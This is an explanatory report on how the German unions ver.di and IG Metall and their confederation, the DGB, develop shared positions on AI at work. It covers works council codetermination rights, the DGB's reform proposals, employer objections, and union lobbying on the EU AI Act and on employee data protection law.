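# How ver.di, the DGB and IG Metall work together on AI policy in Germany

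## The three organisations and the rights they start from

German trade unions press for laws on how employers may use artificial intelligence (AI) at work, and they advise the elected employee representatives who negotiate over particular AI systems in companies and public offices. ver.di does this for services and IG Metall for manufacturing. Both belong to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), which represents its member unions to parliaments and governments. The three organisations' common demands on AI centre on codetermination (Mitbestimmung), the legal right of elected employee representatives to take part in an employer's decisions and, in some matters, to veto them.

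### Two unions and their confederation

IG Metall covers steel and the metal and electrical industries, which include car making and mechanical engineering. It had 2,015,495 members at the turn of 2025/26, 3.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to its background notes for the press, *Hintergrundinformationen zur Jahrespressekonferenz 2026* (2026). About 1.46 million of them were employed, three quarters as blue-collar workers and the rest as salaried staff. Women made up 18.3 percent of the membership.

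ver.di is the second largest DGB union, with somewhat under two million members. It gained members in 2023 and lost some again the year after, as IW's *Gewerkschaftlicher Organisationsgrad* (2026), a brief from an employer-funded economic institute, records. Its field runs from town halls and hospitals through shops, banks and insurers to telecommunications and the media. Office and customer-service software is therefore close to its members' daily work. Nadine Müller heads ver.di's department for innovation and Good Work (Gute Arbeit, the German unions' term for their standard of decent, healthy and self-directed work). Müller (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung*, a slide deck, took workplace examples from Deutsche Telekom, IBM's German business and the insurer Ergo.

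The DGB's eight member unions have about 5.4 million members, roughly seven in ten of whom belong to IG Metall or ver.di. The 5.4 million figure is for May 2026 and comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is openly hostile to the DGB's leadership, but it fits the unions' own figures.

The member unions handle collective bargaining. DGB Berlin-Brandenburg, one of the confederation's districts, says its eight unions negotiate with employers, and IG Metall calls the warning strikes in the metal and electrical industries. The confederation's work is mostly political. Under its statutes, the *Satzung des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2026), the DGB presents union views and demands to the federal parliament, the state parliaments, governments and EU institutions. It also settles disputes between unions and runs a legal service for their members. Each union sets out its tasks and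 aims in its own statutes, which must not contradict the DGB's. A union that wants to change the sectors it covers needs unanimous approval from the DGB board or, failing that, approval from the federal committee, the highest body between congresses.

The DGB has considerable formal power over its member unions. They must carry out the decisions of its congress, federal committee and board, and two thirds of the committee's members can vote to expel a union that defies them. It seems unlikely that IG Metall would be expelled over AI policy. Unions pay 12 percent of their dues income to the confederation, which for IG Metall came to about 77 million euros in 2025.

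### How a joint position comes about

The congress meets every four years and sets the general line. Its 400 delegates are divided among the unions according to how many members each pays contributions for. On the membership figures above, IG Metall would send about 150 and ver.di somewhat fewer, so the two together can carry any ordinary vote, but neither can do so alone. The board meets once a month and consists of four full-time officers and the eight union chairs, so the two big unions have only two of its twelve votes. Both bodies normally decide by a simple majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The DGB can therefore adopt a position that one of its member unions opposes.

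The union executives, the DGB board, the district boards and the confederation's women's and youth committees have the right to put motions to the congress. A committee on which every union must have a seat reviews the motions beforehand. Before the congress of May 2026, the left-wing daily junge Welt reported on a 161-page draft lead motion, then out for internal discussion. Its chapter B covered work, collective bargaining and codetermination, and the motions on those subjects carry the same letter. In the DGB's *Antrag B01*, on democracy at work, the delegates listed AI among the forces putting work and the economy under pressure, along with trade conflicts, climate change and an ageing population. The DGB board filed the DGB's *Antrag B03* (2026), on codetermination itself, and the congress adopted it in amended form.

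A board on which all eight unions sit filed B03, so the text could have started with an official from ver.di or IG Metall, or with the DGB's own staff. The amendments show that somebody wanted changes, but not who wanted them or how much they mattered to them.

Between congresses, the DGB's policy departments write its policy texts. Oliver Suchy, head of the department for policy principles and Good Work, signed the main article on codetermination in *KI in der Arbeitswelt*, a special issue of the DGB's newsletter from February 2026. He writes that "the DGB" has developed a concept and proposes its elements, but that "the DGB and its member unions" expect the legislature to act in the national law that is to implement the EU's AI Act.

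The longer formula also appears in congress motions, and it publicly commits ver.di and IG Metall to a shared formal position. The strength of the commitment depends on the verb. In the DGB's *Antrag B06* (2026), on the rights of employees and unions, the DGB and its members promise only to examine whether Germany should have criminal penalties of the kind other countries use against wage theft and union busting. The unions must carry out a congress motion, whereas a newsletter article by a head of department is good evidence of the line but creates no duty under the statutes. Neither kind of text shows who drafted a demand or how keen each union was on it. Finding that out requires documents that ver.di or IG Metall issued alone.

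### What works councils can already do

The rights that the unions want to extend belong to works councils, not to the unions themselves. Employees in private firms elect these councils, and the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG) sets out the councils' rights. Unions train council members, supply experts and draft model agreements, and many council members are union members. In a speech published by the federal government (Bundesregierung), Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the DGB congress that IG Metall had so far won 80 percent of the seats in that spring's works council elections in metal and steel.

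The strongest right that bears on AI is in section 87(1) no. 6, which gives the works council a say in the introduction and use of technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Under settled case law, a device need only be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer actually plans to do with it. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide for the digital industry association Bitkom, call the scope about as wide as one can imagine. They expect it to regularly cover both stand-alone AI systems and AI components in other software, although they write largely for employers, whom such a broad reading does not favour.

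Where section 87 applies, the employer needs the works council's consent. If they cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation board (Einigungsstelle), with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's ruling then takes the place of an agreement. The works council can therefore hold up a system until there are rules for it, but the board may well allow the system over the council's objections.

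Two court decisions show the limits of the right. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled on employees' use of ChatGPT through a web browser. It held that if the employer has no access to the data from this use, the tool is not suitable for monitoring and the works council has no say under no. 6. In December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse held that data protection law as such lies outside compulsory codetermination under the same provision. Works councils often want an agreement to set deletion periods or the storage location, but on Gehrmann and colleagues' reading of the Hesse decision, they cannot use no. 6 to make the employer accept such terms.

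Other items in section 87(1) can apply alongside it: no. 1 if AI controls access to the building, no. 5 if it draws up holiday schedules, and no. 7 if its use may harm employees' health.

Section 90 applies earlier but is weaker. When an employer plans working methods and processes, including the use of AI, it must inform the works council in good time and hand over the necessary documents. It must explain how the tool works and what effects it will have, and then discuss the plans with the council. After that it may go ahead even if the council objects.

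Section 95 concerns selection guidelines, the criteria by which an employer decides whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. The works council must consent to these guidelines, and subsection 2a makes clear that this also applies when the employer uses AI to draw them up. Its consent covers the guidelines, not each decision based on them. Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows people, in principle, to refuse to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

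Under Section 80(3), a works council can normally bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense only if it needs one to do its job. Since 2021, an expert automatically counts as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer can no longer object that the council already knows enough or that the IT department can explain the system. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the fee. If they can't, the council has to ask the labour court to replace the employer's consent, which takes time while the project continues.

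Müller was unimpressed by the 2021 reform, the Works Council Modernisation Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz). ver.di had asked for easier access to experts in general, and in Müller's account the legislature granted it only for AI and did nothing more. This account is slightly unfair, because the act also added AI to sections 90 and 95. But those additions mainly clarified that existing rights also apply to AI, while the expert rule immediately changed what a works council could do.

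Public administration has staff councils instead of works councils, and none of these sections applies to them. A federal act governs staff councils in federal offices, and each of the sixteen states has its own law for state and local government. This matters a lot to ver.di, which organises much of the public sector. Staff councils can still negotiate far-reaching rules. The DGB's discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt* describes a framework service agreement that Stuttgart's general staff council secured. Before the city uses an AI application, it must assess whether the application can still be steered through codetermination at all and how it affects work intensity.

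### A call centre and a factory

Two invented but ordinary firms each have a works council. One is a call centre that wants software to record employees' conversations with customers, transcribe them and rate them for tone and speed. The other is a factory that wants to use cameras and image recognition to find faulty parts on a conveyor belt. The factory's system stores pictures of the parts but nothing about the people who made them.

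| Provision | Call centre | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Section 90: information and consultation | Applies | Applies |
| Section 80(3): outside expert on AI | Applies | Applies |
| Section 87(1) no. 6: consent to technical monitoring | Applies | Does not apply |
| Section 95(2a): consent to selection guidelines | Applies if AI helps set criteria for, say, transfers or dismissals | Does not apply |

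The works council is in a strong position in the call centre because the software can hardly work without producing data on individual performance. This holds even if management promises to use the ratings only for training. The software stays off until there is an agreement or a ruling. The council might demand that team leaders see only team averages, or that no formal warning be based on a rating. If it believes that constant scoring makes people ill, it can add protective measures under no. 7.

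The factory's works council receives the documents, hires its expert and argues its case, but it cannot block the system. Suppose the cameras do the work of four of the six people who now check parts by eye. The system matters more to those four than a conversation rating does to most call centre agents, yet the council has less say over it because the cameras don't watch employees. If the change amounts to a major restructuring, the council can use sections 111 and 112 of the act to force a social plan that compensates those affected, but it cannot force the firm to keep the inspectors.

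Section 87 would apply to the inspection system if it also logged the workstation and minute at which each fault arose, because a supervisor with the shift plan could then trace faults to individuals. A works council in such a factory therefore has good reason to check the log files closely, even if it is mainly worried about jobs.

The unions see a gap in these rights because AI as such is not a ground for codetermination. Ernesto Klengel, co-editor of a handbook on AI for works councils reviewed in the DGB newsletter, points out that councils have to rely on provisions such as sections 87 and 90. They can veto a system if it could monitor people, but they mostly have only a right to be consulted about its effects on staffing, workload or the content of jobs. If management at the call centre later uses the recorded conversations to build a chatbot that takes over half the calls, the veto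 over monitoring does not give the council a right to protect the jobs.

Employers can reasonably reply that they already need the works council's consent for a large share of the AI they buy, because most office software has user accounts and keeps logs, and the courts apply a broad test. Works councils can ask for training or job guarantees in return for that consent, and Gehrmann and colleagues themselves advise firms to cover all the council's participation rights in a single agreement. But this leverage is limited. If talks fail and the matter goes to a conciliation board, the board can impose terms only on subjects open to compulsory codetermination, which under no. 6 do not include a promise to keep jobs.

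A works council also cannot force the employer to sign a framework agreement, which would set one procedure for introducing any AI system so that the two sides don't have to negotiate a new one each time. Suchy says Bosch, IBM, Deutsche Telekom, the city of Stuttgart and the Federal Employment Agency have good procedures of this kind, and explains that they work because those employers saw an advantage in them. At other employers, Suchy writes, agreements on AI remain the exception. Müller found that the 2021 reform lacked a binding right for works councils to take part in the whole process of introducing AI, whether or not the system can monitor anyone.

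## Joint proposals for codetermination over AI

Müller wanted works councils to take part in the whole process of introducing AI. The DGB had proposed such a process in January 2019 under the name "Gute Arbeit by design" (Good Work by design). The DGB said that developers and employers should consider working conditions while they are still deciding what a system is for, and that employees should help set that purpose. The proposal has changed little since then, but the DGB now wants it enforced by law.

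### Good Work by design

The DGB's March 2020 concept paper *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit* divides the process into four steps and lists questions for each.

1. Management and employee representatives settle the goals, risks and limits of the planned system and record the goals in a form that someone can check later. They also work out which groups of employees it will affect, and try to sign an agreement on how they will negotiate.
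2. The vendor supplies a kind of package leaflet on the system, covering the criteria behind its decisions, the quality of its data and the ways to trace and correct a wrong result. The DGB also wants a certification procedure for vendors.
3. The two sides decide whether the system needs personal data at all, who may see the data and how long the employer may keep them.
4. They estimate the consequences for jobs, workload, health and employees' freedom to make their own decisions, and check whether people need retraining and will get extra time for it.

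After the second step, they also grade the application by how critical it is and may rule it out. The federal government's Data Ethics Commission had published a similar scale in October 2019, based on how severe and likely the harm from an algorithm would be. The DGB complained that the commission had not considered the special conditions of the workplace.

In the factory with the inspection cameras, following the first and fourth steps would mean discussing the inspectors' jobs before anyone ordered a camera. But the 2020 paper did not oblige anyone to take those steps. The DGB offered its questions as orientation, explicitly not as a checklist, and thought that firms without a works council should also agree on goals with their staff. The DGB said that the government's AI platform (Plattform Lernende Systeme) and an ethics council for personnel software broadly shared its approach, though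 agreeing committed them to little while the process was voluntary.

### The draft law of 2022

The 2020 paper carries only the DGB's name. A research volume from the following year has authors from closer to the two unions. In *Beschäftigteninteressen und Regulierungserfordernisse bei KI-Anwendungen*, Hoppe and Hermes (2021) dealt with employees' interests and the need to regulate AI applications. Adrian Hermes worked for IG Metall, and Markus Hoppe worked for INPUT Consulting, which has also analysed survey data on working conditions for ver.di. The research institute Fraunhofer IAO edited the volume as part of its SmartAIwork project, and ver.di later wrote a position paper with the institute, *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026). The 2021 volume is evidence of contact between experts, but it did not commit either union to anything.

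A much weightier joint text appeared in April 2022, when twelve authors published a draft for a new Works Constitution Act in the labour law journal Arbeit und Recht. According to Böckler Impuls (2022), a newsletter of the DGB's Hans Böckler Foundation, they came from the DGB unions, the foundation and university law institutes. Wenckebach (2023), one of the twelve, names them all and cites the text as the DGB's draft. The union lawyers among them included Kerstin Jerchel, who worked on codetermination at ver.di, and Verena zu Dohna, who did the same at IG Metall. Thomas Klebe, formerly IG Metall's chief lawyer, took part for the foundation's Hugo Sinzheimer Institute for labour law. It is unclear from the list of names who wrote which clause.

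None of the six priorities in the Böckler Impuls summary mentions AI, but several would have applied to it. At present, a works council may propose measures to protect jobs, and the employer must discuss them. Under the draft, the council would have had a right of codetermination over these measures, and the conciliation board would have made a binding decision in any dispute. The council would also have had a say in staffing plans at companies with more than 20 employees. On training, it would have had a right of initiative, which would have let it make its own demands and take them to the board if the employer refused.

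Under the proposals, the factory's council could have asked for other posts and retraining for the four inspectors, and the board could have imposed a solution. The council would probably still have had no veto over the cameras themselves. The call centre's council would have gained less, since it can already block the rating software. But the proposals also included codetermination over data protection measures, which would have allowed the call centre's council to press for deletion periods. The Hesse court later placed these outside section 87(1) no. 6.

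Giving works councils a say whenever jobs or training are at stake avoids disputes over whether the software counts as AI. But the draft also called for codetermination on environmental protection, an hour a week of paid "democracy time" for employees, an end to most exemptions for church employers, and the prosecution of people who obstruct works councils even where nobody files a complaint. A government that wanted only rules for AI would have had to separate those from the rest of the draft.

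The unions wanted a major reform of the Works Constitution Act. Höhn (2022), in *Kampf um eine demokratische Arbeitswelt geht in neue Runde*, a Böckler Foundation dossier, contrasted their push with the small reform that seemed possible at the time. The DGB (2022) wrote in its newsletter that the act was last fundamentally reformed in 1972, though it acknowledged that the 2021 reform had closed some gaps. The legislature also amended the act substantially in 2001, so the 1972 date makes the law look older than it is.

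In a statement to the Bundestag, Kummert found that a parliamentary motion had taken up many of the draft's suggestions, including compulsory codetermination on staffing, training and employee data. Kummert thought this was right but had some practical criticisms. The proposals did not become law, and the DGB repeated several of them in 2026.

### The concept of February 2026

The DGB again focuses specifically on AI in the concept that Suchy presented in its newsletter. The concept combines the process from 2020 with enforceable rights like those in the 2022 draft.

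Codetermination would begin before the employer buys a system. Management, the IT and personnel departments, the works or staff council and the employees concerned would take part from the start. Because AI systems can change while they are in use, the council's involvement would continue after launch.

However, a lot of AI enters firms without anyone buying it. Procurement rules don't cover a clerk who drafts letters with a private chatbot account, for example. The DGB itself cites a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees by the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Employers had officially introduced the most important AI application for only 48.6 percent of those who had increased their use of AI, and for 24.3 percent of those whose use had stayed level.

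With a right of initiative, works councils could open negotiations over AI tools that are already in use. The DGB wants this right to be comprehensive. It also wants works councils to be able to enforce framework agreements, so that employers could no longer decline to sign them. IG Metall already advises works councils on such agreements in its guide *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

Agreements on AI may be less rare than Suchy's word "exception" suggests. In a survey by IGBCE, the DGB's union for mining, chemicals and energy, a third of roughly 10,000 respondents said that their company had a works agreement on AI. A survey by the Weizenbaum Institute gives the DGB a stronger argument, because it found that codetermination was not cooperative in half of the firms. A voluntary procedure is least likely to come about in those firms, but an imposed one is also most likely to become a formality there,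 and the concept offers no real solution to that.

Under a framework agreement, employer and council would use a traffic-light system to sort AI applications by risk and by how much regulation they need. Suchy does not define the colours. A translation program without user accounts might be green and go into use at once. The factory's cameras might be amber, because they threaten jobs but do not monitor anyone, and the call centre's rating software would surely be red. If management did the sorting alone, it might well class the cameras as green. This is one reason why the system needs the enforceable agreement, which would let the conciliation board settle the criteria if the two sides failed to.

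The workplace impact assessment would be mandatory for AI in general, because the DGB believes that risks always depend on where and how a firm uses a system. It would cover effects on jobs and staffing, work organisation, job roles, health, training needs, responsibility and the use of data. It would also include the data protection assessment that EU law already requires for high-risk processing. In the factory, management would have to estimate how many inspection jobs it expected to lose, but the estimate alone would not save them.

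The most far-reaching demand in the DGB's concept, which takes up a single sentence, is to turn rights to information into enforceable codetermination over the planning of workplaces and work organisation, over staffing plans, and over how the employer communicates with employees and involves them. The factory's works council could then negotiate over the whole reorganisation and call in the conciliation board if talks failed. Employers have more to fear from this than from the traffic light, and it would reach well beyond AI if the legislature wrote it in general terms.

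Under the concept, the same rights would also apply when a third party runs the AI for the employer, and works and staff councils would have their own AI infrastructure so that they can check systems better. A separate part deals with employee data.

### Stuttgart's procedure

The DGB based its concept on the practice of employers such as the city of Stuttgart. The city's framework service agreement covers digitalisation and IT in general, including AI.

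Suppose the city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking permits and changes of address. The assessment that the agreement requires could reveal two problems. The vendor might be able to change the chatbot's behaviour every month without telling the city, which would leave codetermination little influence over it. The work could also become more intense, because if the chatbot takes all the easy questions, staff may spend the whole day on complicated cases and angry callers, even with fewer enquiries. According to the DGB's discussion paper, the agreement also gives employees and staff council members a right to training.

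Stuttgart's staff council won two prizes for the agreement, the German staff council prize and a codetermination prize from the DGB in Baden-Württemberg. The second came from the DGB itself, and neither shows much about how the procedure has worked for the people in the offices. Accounts of the agreement's origin differ slightly. Suchy counts Stuttgart among the employers that took this path out of self-interest, while according to the discussion paper, the staff council pushed the agreement through. Both may be true, since an employer can come to see an advantage in something it first resisted.

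Stuttgart also shows a gap in the DGB's 2026 concept. The concept mentions staff councils, but the detailed legal changes it proposes are to the Works Constitution Act. Staff councils would get the same rights only if the federal parliament and all sixteen states also changed their staff council laws. This is a bigger problem for ver.di than for IG Metall.

### The employers' objections

The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), the DGB's counterpart, is mainly worried about delay. Its position paper *KI im Betrieb* (2024), from December, insisted that changes to labour law, particularly on codetermination and employee data, must not make it harder or slower to introduce AI at work. It also opposed "German gold-plating", meaning national rules stricter than the EU's AI Act, and warned of a patchwork of rules within the EU. The BDA's *AI at work* (2026), from February, is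 directed at Brussels and a possible EU law on AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or rate employees. It too asked for innovation to come before new legislation.

The worry about delay is reasonable, because the DGB wants works councils to have enforceable rights over work organisation and staffing as well as monitoring. The DGB replies that clear rules would give employers legal certainty, simplify procedures and prevent conflicts. This is plausible for a large company that buys dozens of AI tools a year, because it could negotiate the procedure once and then approve harmless tools quickly. A firm with 60 employees and one new program would still have to negotiate, but it would save little effort afterwards.

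The DGB also cites research on firms that introduced robots by the ifo Institute, which it describes as close to business. Three years after automation, incomes were 10 percent higher in firms with codetermination, and productivity was 30 percent higher than in firms without a works council. These figures are evidence against the idea that works councils prevent firms from succeeding with new technology. They are weaker support for new rights, since the councils in the study used existing ones. Firms with works councils also tend to be larger, which may explain part of the gap.

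IW, the employer-funded institute, told the Bundestag that codetermination remains a pillar of the German labour market, but it rejected demands for wider rights. It also reported that the share of private firms with at least five employees that have a works council fell from 13 percent in 2000 to 8 percent in 2022. Councils remain standard in firms with more than 500 employees, so they represent far more than 8 percent of the workforce. But extending councils' rights does not help employees in firms without one. The 2022 draft did propose a yearly meeting in such firms to tell employees how to elect a council.

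Ernesto Klengel, who directs the Hugo Sinzheimer Institute, wrote in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that standards that apply beyond a single firm will be indispensable in the medium term. Agreements between unions and employers' associations could provide some of these standards, and the BDA spoke favorably of such agreements in 2024.

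By September 2026 employers also wanted to restrict and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that they could act more freely in crises and restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). IG Metall responded in its own name and objected to anyone treating works councils and their rights as a "nice-to-have" (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). The dispute was about restructuring in general, but it matters for AI because a works council has only restructuring law left to rely on if AI puts many jobs at risk at once.

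The DGB and the BDA negotiated over AI and in December 2026 reached a common position on its opportunities for the economy, but they could not agree on the role of codetermination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The DGB had little room to compromise. That March, its district DGB Niedersachsen – Bremen – Sachsen-Anhalt had again called codetermination a central condition for using AI in employees' interests, in *Gerechter Wandel mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). The employers can accept the stalemate more easily, because works councils' rights over AI stay as they are until the Bundestag changes the law.

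## Lobbying on the EU AI Act and employee data protection

The unions also sought new EU rules on AI at work. The European Commission based its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on the EU's powers over the internal market. A law on that basis can set conditions for selling and using AI systems, but in the DGB's view it could not regulate codetermination. The DGB therefore asked for strict duties on AI that affects employees and an opening clause letting member states add their own workplace rules.

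The DGB published its main papers on the Act under its own name and did not name ver.di or IG Metall in them. It referred to "the DGB and its member unions" in the 2022 and 2026 papers, but not in those from 2021, 2023 and 2024.

### The DGB's demands and the final Act

The DGB (2021) set out its first full list of demands in November. The Commission wanted to classify AI at work as high-risk only if it was used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks, or monitoring and rating performance. The DGB wanted the class to include every system meant for decisions on starting, running or ending an employment relationship, as well as AI in machines that work with people. It also wanted independent bodies to test these systems, because the draft let vendors declare for themselves that they met the rules. It wanted the opening clause to follow Article 88 of the General Data Protection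 Regulation (GDPR), which allows national laws and collective agreements to set more specific rules on employee data.

This list covered concerns of both IG Metall's and ver.di's members. People work next to robots mainly in factories where IG Metall organises workers. The DGB also called for a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, at least at work, because police systems in public places would also capture ambulance crews, street cleaners and public transport staff, many of whom ver.di organises.

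For a Bundestag hearing in September 2022, the DGB repeated most of these demands on behalf of its member unions. Its *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022) therefore commits ver.di and IG Metall to the broad high-risk class, independent testing, the biometric ban and the opening clause. If the clause failed, an EU directive could set minimum standards for AI at work instead.

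The position the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 included an opening clause. It also added a second test, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The DGB welcomed the clause and rejected the test in its *KI-Verordnung der EU (AI Act)* (2023). If the legislators insisted on the test, the DGB wanted employers to assess the effects of every AI system at work before it was classified, and it drafted wording for this.

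In October the DGB (2023) proposed a compromise for the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. All AI models would have to meet minimum standards, and an impact assessment would be compulsory in high-risk areas such as employment. Unions and employers would then help decide which applications in those areas were high-risk, and these would need a more detailed assessment in the workplace. By then the DGB had softened its demand for independent testing and asked only that an external check be possible.

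It got some of what it wanted in the final Act:

| DGB demand | AI Act |
|---|---|
| High-risk status for all AI used in employment decisions | High-risk status for listed uses, with exceptions |
| Independent testing | Vendors of employment systems can check their own products |
| Information for employees and their representatives | Employers must inform both before they use high-risk AI at work |
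| Impact assessment by employers | Mainly for public bodies and private firms that provide public services |
| Rights for the people affected | Right to complain to an authority and to have certain decisions explained |
| Opening clause | Article 2(11) |

In *KI-Verordnung der EU* (May 2024), the DGB welcomed the final AI Act but expected its duty to inform employee representatives to add little in Germany, where works and staff councils already have such rights. The Act's impact assessment helps ver.di's members in public administration more than IG Metall's in factories. The DGB also commented on copyright, on which ver.di has its own demands.

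The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If the call centre's rating software worked out from an agent's voice that she was annoyed, the employer could not use that function, even with the works council's consent.

The AI Act's opening clause was the DGB's biggest success. It lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. Without it, an employer could have argued that the Act left no room for stricter German rules. But the clause gives works councils no new rights until the Bundestag legislates.

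### The exception in Article 6(3)

The second test survived in a more precise form. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk. This can apply when the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing proper human review.
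- It prepares an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system on the high-risk list always remains high-risk if it profiles people, so the call centre's rating software would be unlikely to qualify for an exemption. The factory's cameras are not on the list because they inspect parts rather than people.

The vendor makes the initial classification and must document its reasons. The DGB objects that the risk depends on how an employer uses the system. Suppose a program turns interviewers' notes into a one-page summary of each applicant, and this does not count as profiling. The vendor can call it preparation for a human assessment. A personnel manager at one firm may read the summaries alongside the full notes, while one at another firm, with 200 applicants, reads only the summaries and misses anything the program leaves out. The vendor cannot know in advance how the buyer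 will use the program.

In 2024 the DGB thought the criteria were an improvement on judging risks in advance without context, though it still wanted to examine whether the test made sense. By March 2026 it considered the test fundamentally unsuitable for employment and wanted the legislators to delete it.

There is a good argument for classifying systems early, since a vendor has to know its duties before it builds and sells a product. The Act also covers some later changes, so an employer that makes a system high-risk by giving it a new purpose takes on the vendor's duties. But this rule does not cover the summaries, because their official purpose stays the same and only the manager's reliance on them changes.

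The DGB's remedy also has a weakness. It would make all the listed employment uses high-risk and leave national law to distinguish between them under the opening clause, which only permits rules that are better for employees. Germany could therefore add duties for dangerous systems, but it could not use the clause to exempt the vendor of a harmless CV formatter from EU duties. The objection to Article 6(3) is convincing, but a compulsory assessment by the employer, which the DGB also wants, would answer it better than deletion alone.

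### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed changes to the Act. They were part of the Digital Omnibus, which also covered data law. The DGB's *Stellungnahme zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 12 March, again presents the main demands as those of the DGB and its member unions. IG Metall also has its own view of rules for industrial AI.

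The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that standards, guidelines and other suitable support were available. Even without this confirmation, the rules would have started by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In its statement, the DGB objected to an unlimited postponement but did not mention these final dates. It asked for its revised version of the rules to take effect without unnecessary delay.

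The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to the Commission's two final dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The DGB therefore did not win an earlier start date, and employees have to wait another sixteen months for the protection. The postponed rules include the duty to inform employee representatives. In the meantime, German works councils can rely on section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, but employee representatives in countries with weaker rights may have nothing comparable.

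The Commission also wanted to extend relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", with up to 750 employees and 150 million euros in turnover. These mid-caps would get simpler documentation and milder penalties. The DGB accepted extra help for small firms but rejected special rules for any firm with a three-digit workforce and exemptions for whole industries. It argued mainly that exempting more and more firms defeats the purpose of the rules and makes competition unfair. Taken literally, the DGB's limit would also cut back existing relief, which covers firms with up to 250 employees.

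Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, requires vendors and employers to ensure that their staff know enough about the AI they work with. The Commission proposed replacing this duty with a recommendation. The DGB wanted to keep it for employers, because people can't supervise a system they don't understand. The duty also helps works councils, which can cite it when they ask for training.

The registration dispute stems from the exception in Article 6(3). Vendors that used the exception had to enter their systems in an EU database, and the Commission wanted to drop this requirement. The DGB replied that entering basic information takes little effort. Without the database, authorities could not see how often vendors used the exception or in which industries. Keeping the requirement was a sensible fallback for the DGB, which would have preferred to abolish the exception.

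### Germany's implementing law

The DGB and its member unions had expected the Bundestag to use the AI Act's opening clause in the German law that implements the Act. The Bundestag scheduled its debate and vote on the government's bill for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and the law took effect on 29 July. It determines which authorities are responsible, promotes innovation and sets fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). None of this concerns employees' rights at work, so the Bundestag does not appear to have used the clause.

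The law also gave the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy, the central role in supervision. In 2021 the DGB had suggested separate agencies for AI in work and education. These would combine technical knowledge with expertise in data protection, workplace safety and discrimination, and draw on the experience of unions and employers.

The opening clause has no deadline, so the Bundestag could still use it when it next amends the Works Constitution Act or in a law on employee data.

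### The draft laws on employee data

The unions have wanted a separate law on employee data for years. The DGB's *Entwurf eines Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2022), published on 9 February, is a complete bill with 40 sections and bears only the DGB's name.

Its most important rule, section 29, would bar employers from using data against employees if they had processed it in breach of the law or a collective agreement. If the call centre had agreed to delete ratings after three months but kept them for a year, it could not rely on an old rating in court to justify a dismissal. The employer would have to prove that it had processed the data lawfully, and the agent's later consent would not remedy the breach.

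Section 21 would ban secret monitoring altogether and allow permanent monitoring only in exceptional cases where employees' safety requires it. Software that rates every call all day would be very hard to justify under this rule. Section 34 would allow a union represented in a firm, such as ver.di or IG Metall, to sue over data protection breaches. It would not give works councils this right.

The draft is less convincing on AI. Section 17 would forbid employers to use employee data for scoring or profiling beyond the purposes they had named in advance. The same sentence would ban processing the data with AI software, but it is unclear whether this ban applies only to purposes not named in advance. Read strictly, it would prohibit many ordinary office tools. Yet section 12 would allow AI in recruitment if applicants know about it beforehand and a person makes the final decision.

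By February 2026 the DGB had a narrower demand. It acknowledged that AI assistants need employee data for feedback, but wanted the law to exclude AI forecasts of individual or group performance. It also wanted employees to face no sanctions for how they deal with AI recommendations. A call centre agent could then ignore a sentence suggested by the software without risking a formal warning.

The need for a new law became more urgent in March 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-34/21. A staff council for teachers in Hesse had challenged the state's rules on livestreamed lessons. The court held that national provisions on employee data must be more specific than the GDPR. If they merely repeat its general conditions, courts must disregard them unless they have another basis in the GDPR. The ruling undermined section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the main federal provision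 on employee data, because its wording is almost the same as that of the Hessian rule. Section 9 of the DGB's draft reuses much of that wording, but the rules around it are far more specific.

The federal labour and interior ministries responded that year with key points for a law, *Vorschläge für einen modernen Beschäftigtendatenschutz*. They wanted to allow permanent monitoring only in narrow exceptions and to stop employers from building complete performance profiles. For AI, they mainly promised more transparency. On the DGB's central demand, they agreed only to examine whether courts should exclude unlawfully processed data.

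The labour ministry's draft of October 2024 went further. It would generally have barred the use of such data against employees in court and given works councils a say in appointing and dismissing data protection officers. Bitkom (2025) opposed both, arguing that judges should decide which evidence to admit and that an officer who depends on the works council's approval cannot supervise the council independently. The second objection is reasonable, although an officer appointed by the employer alone also has to supervise the employer.

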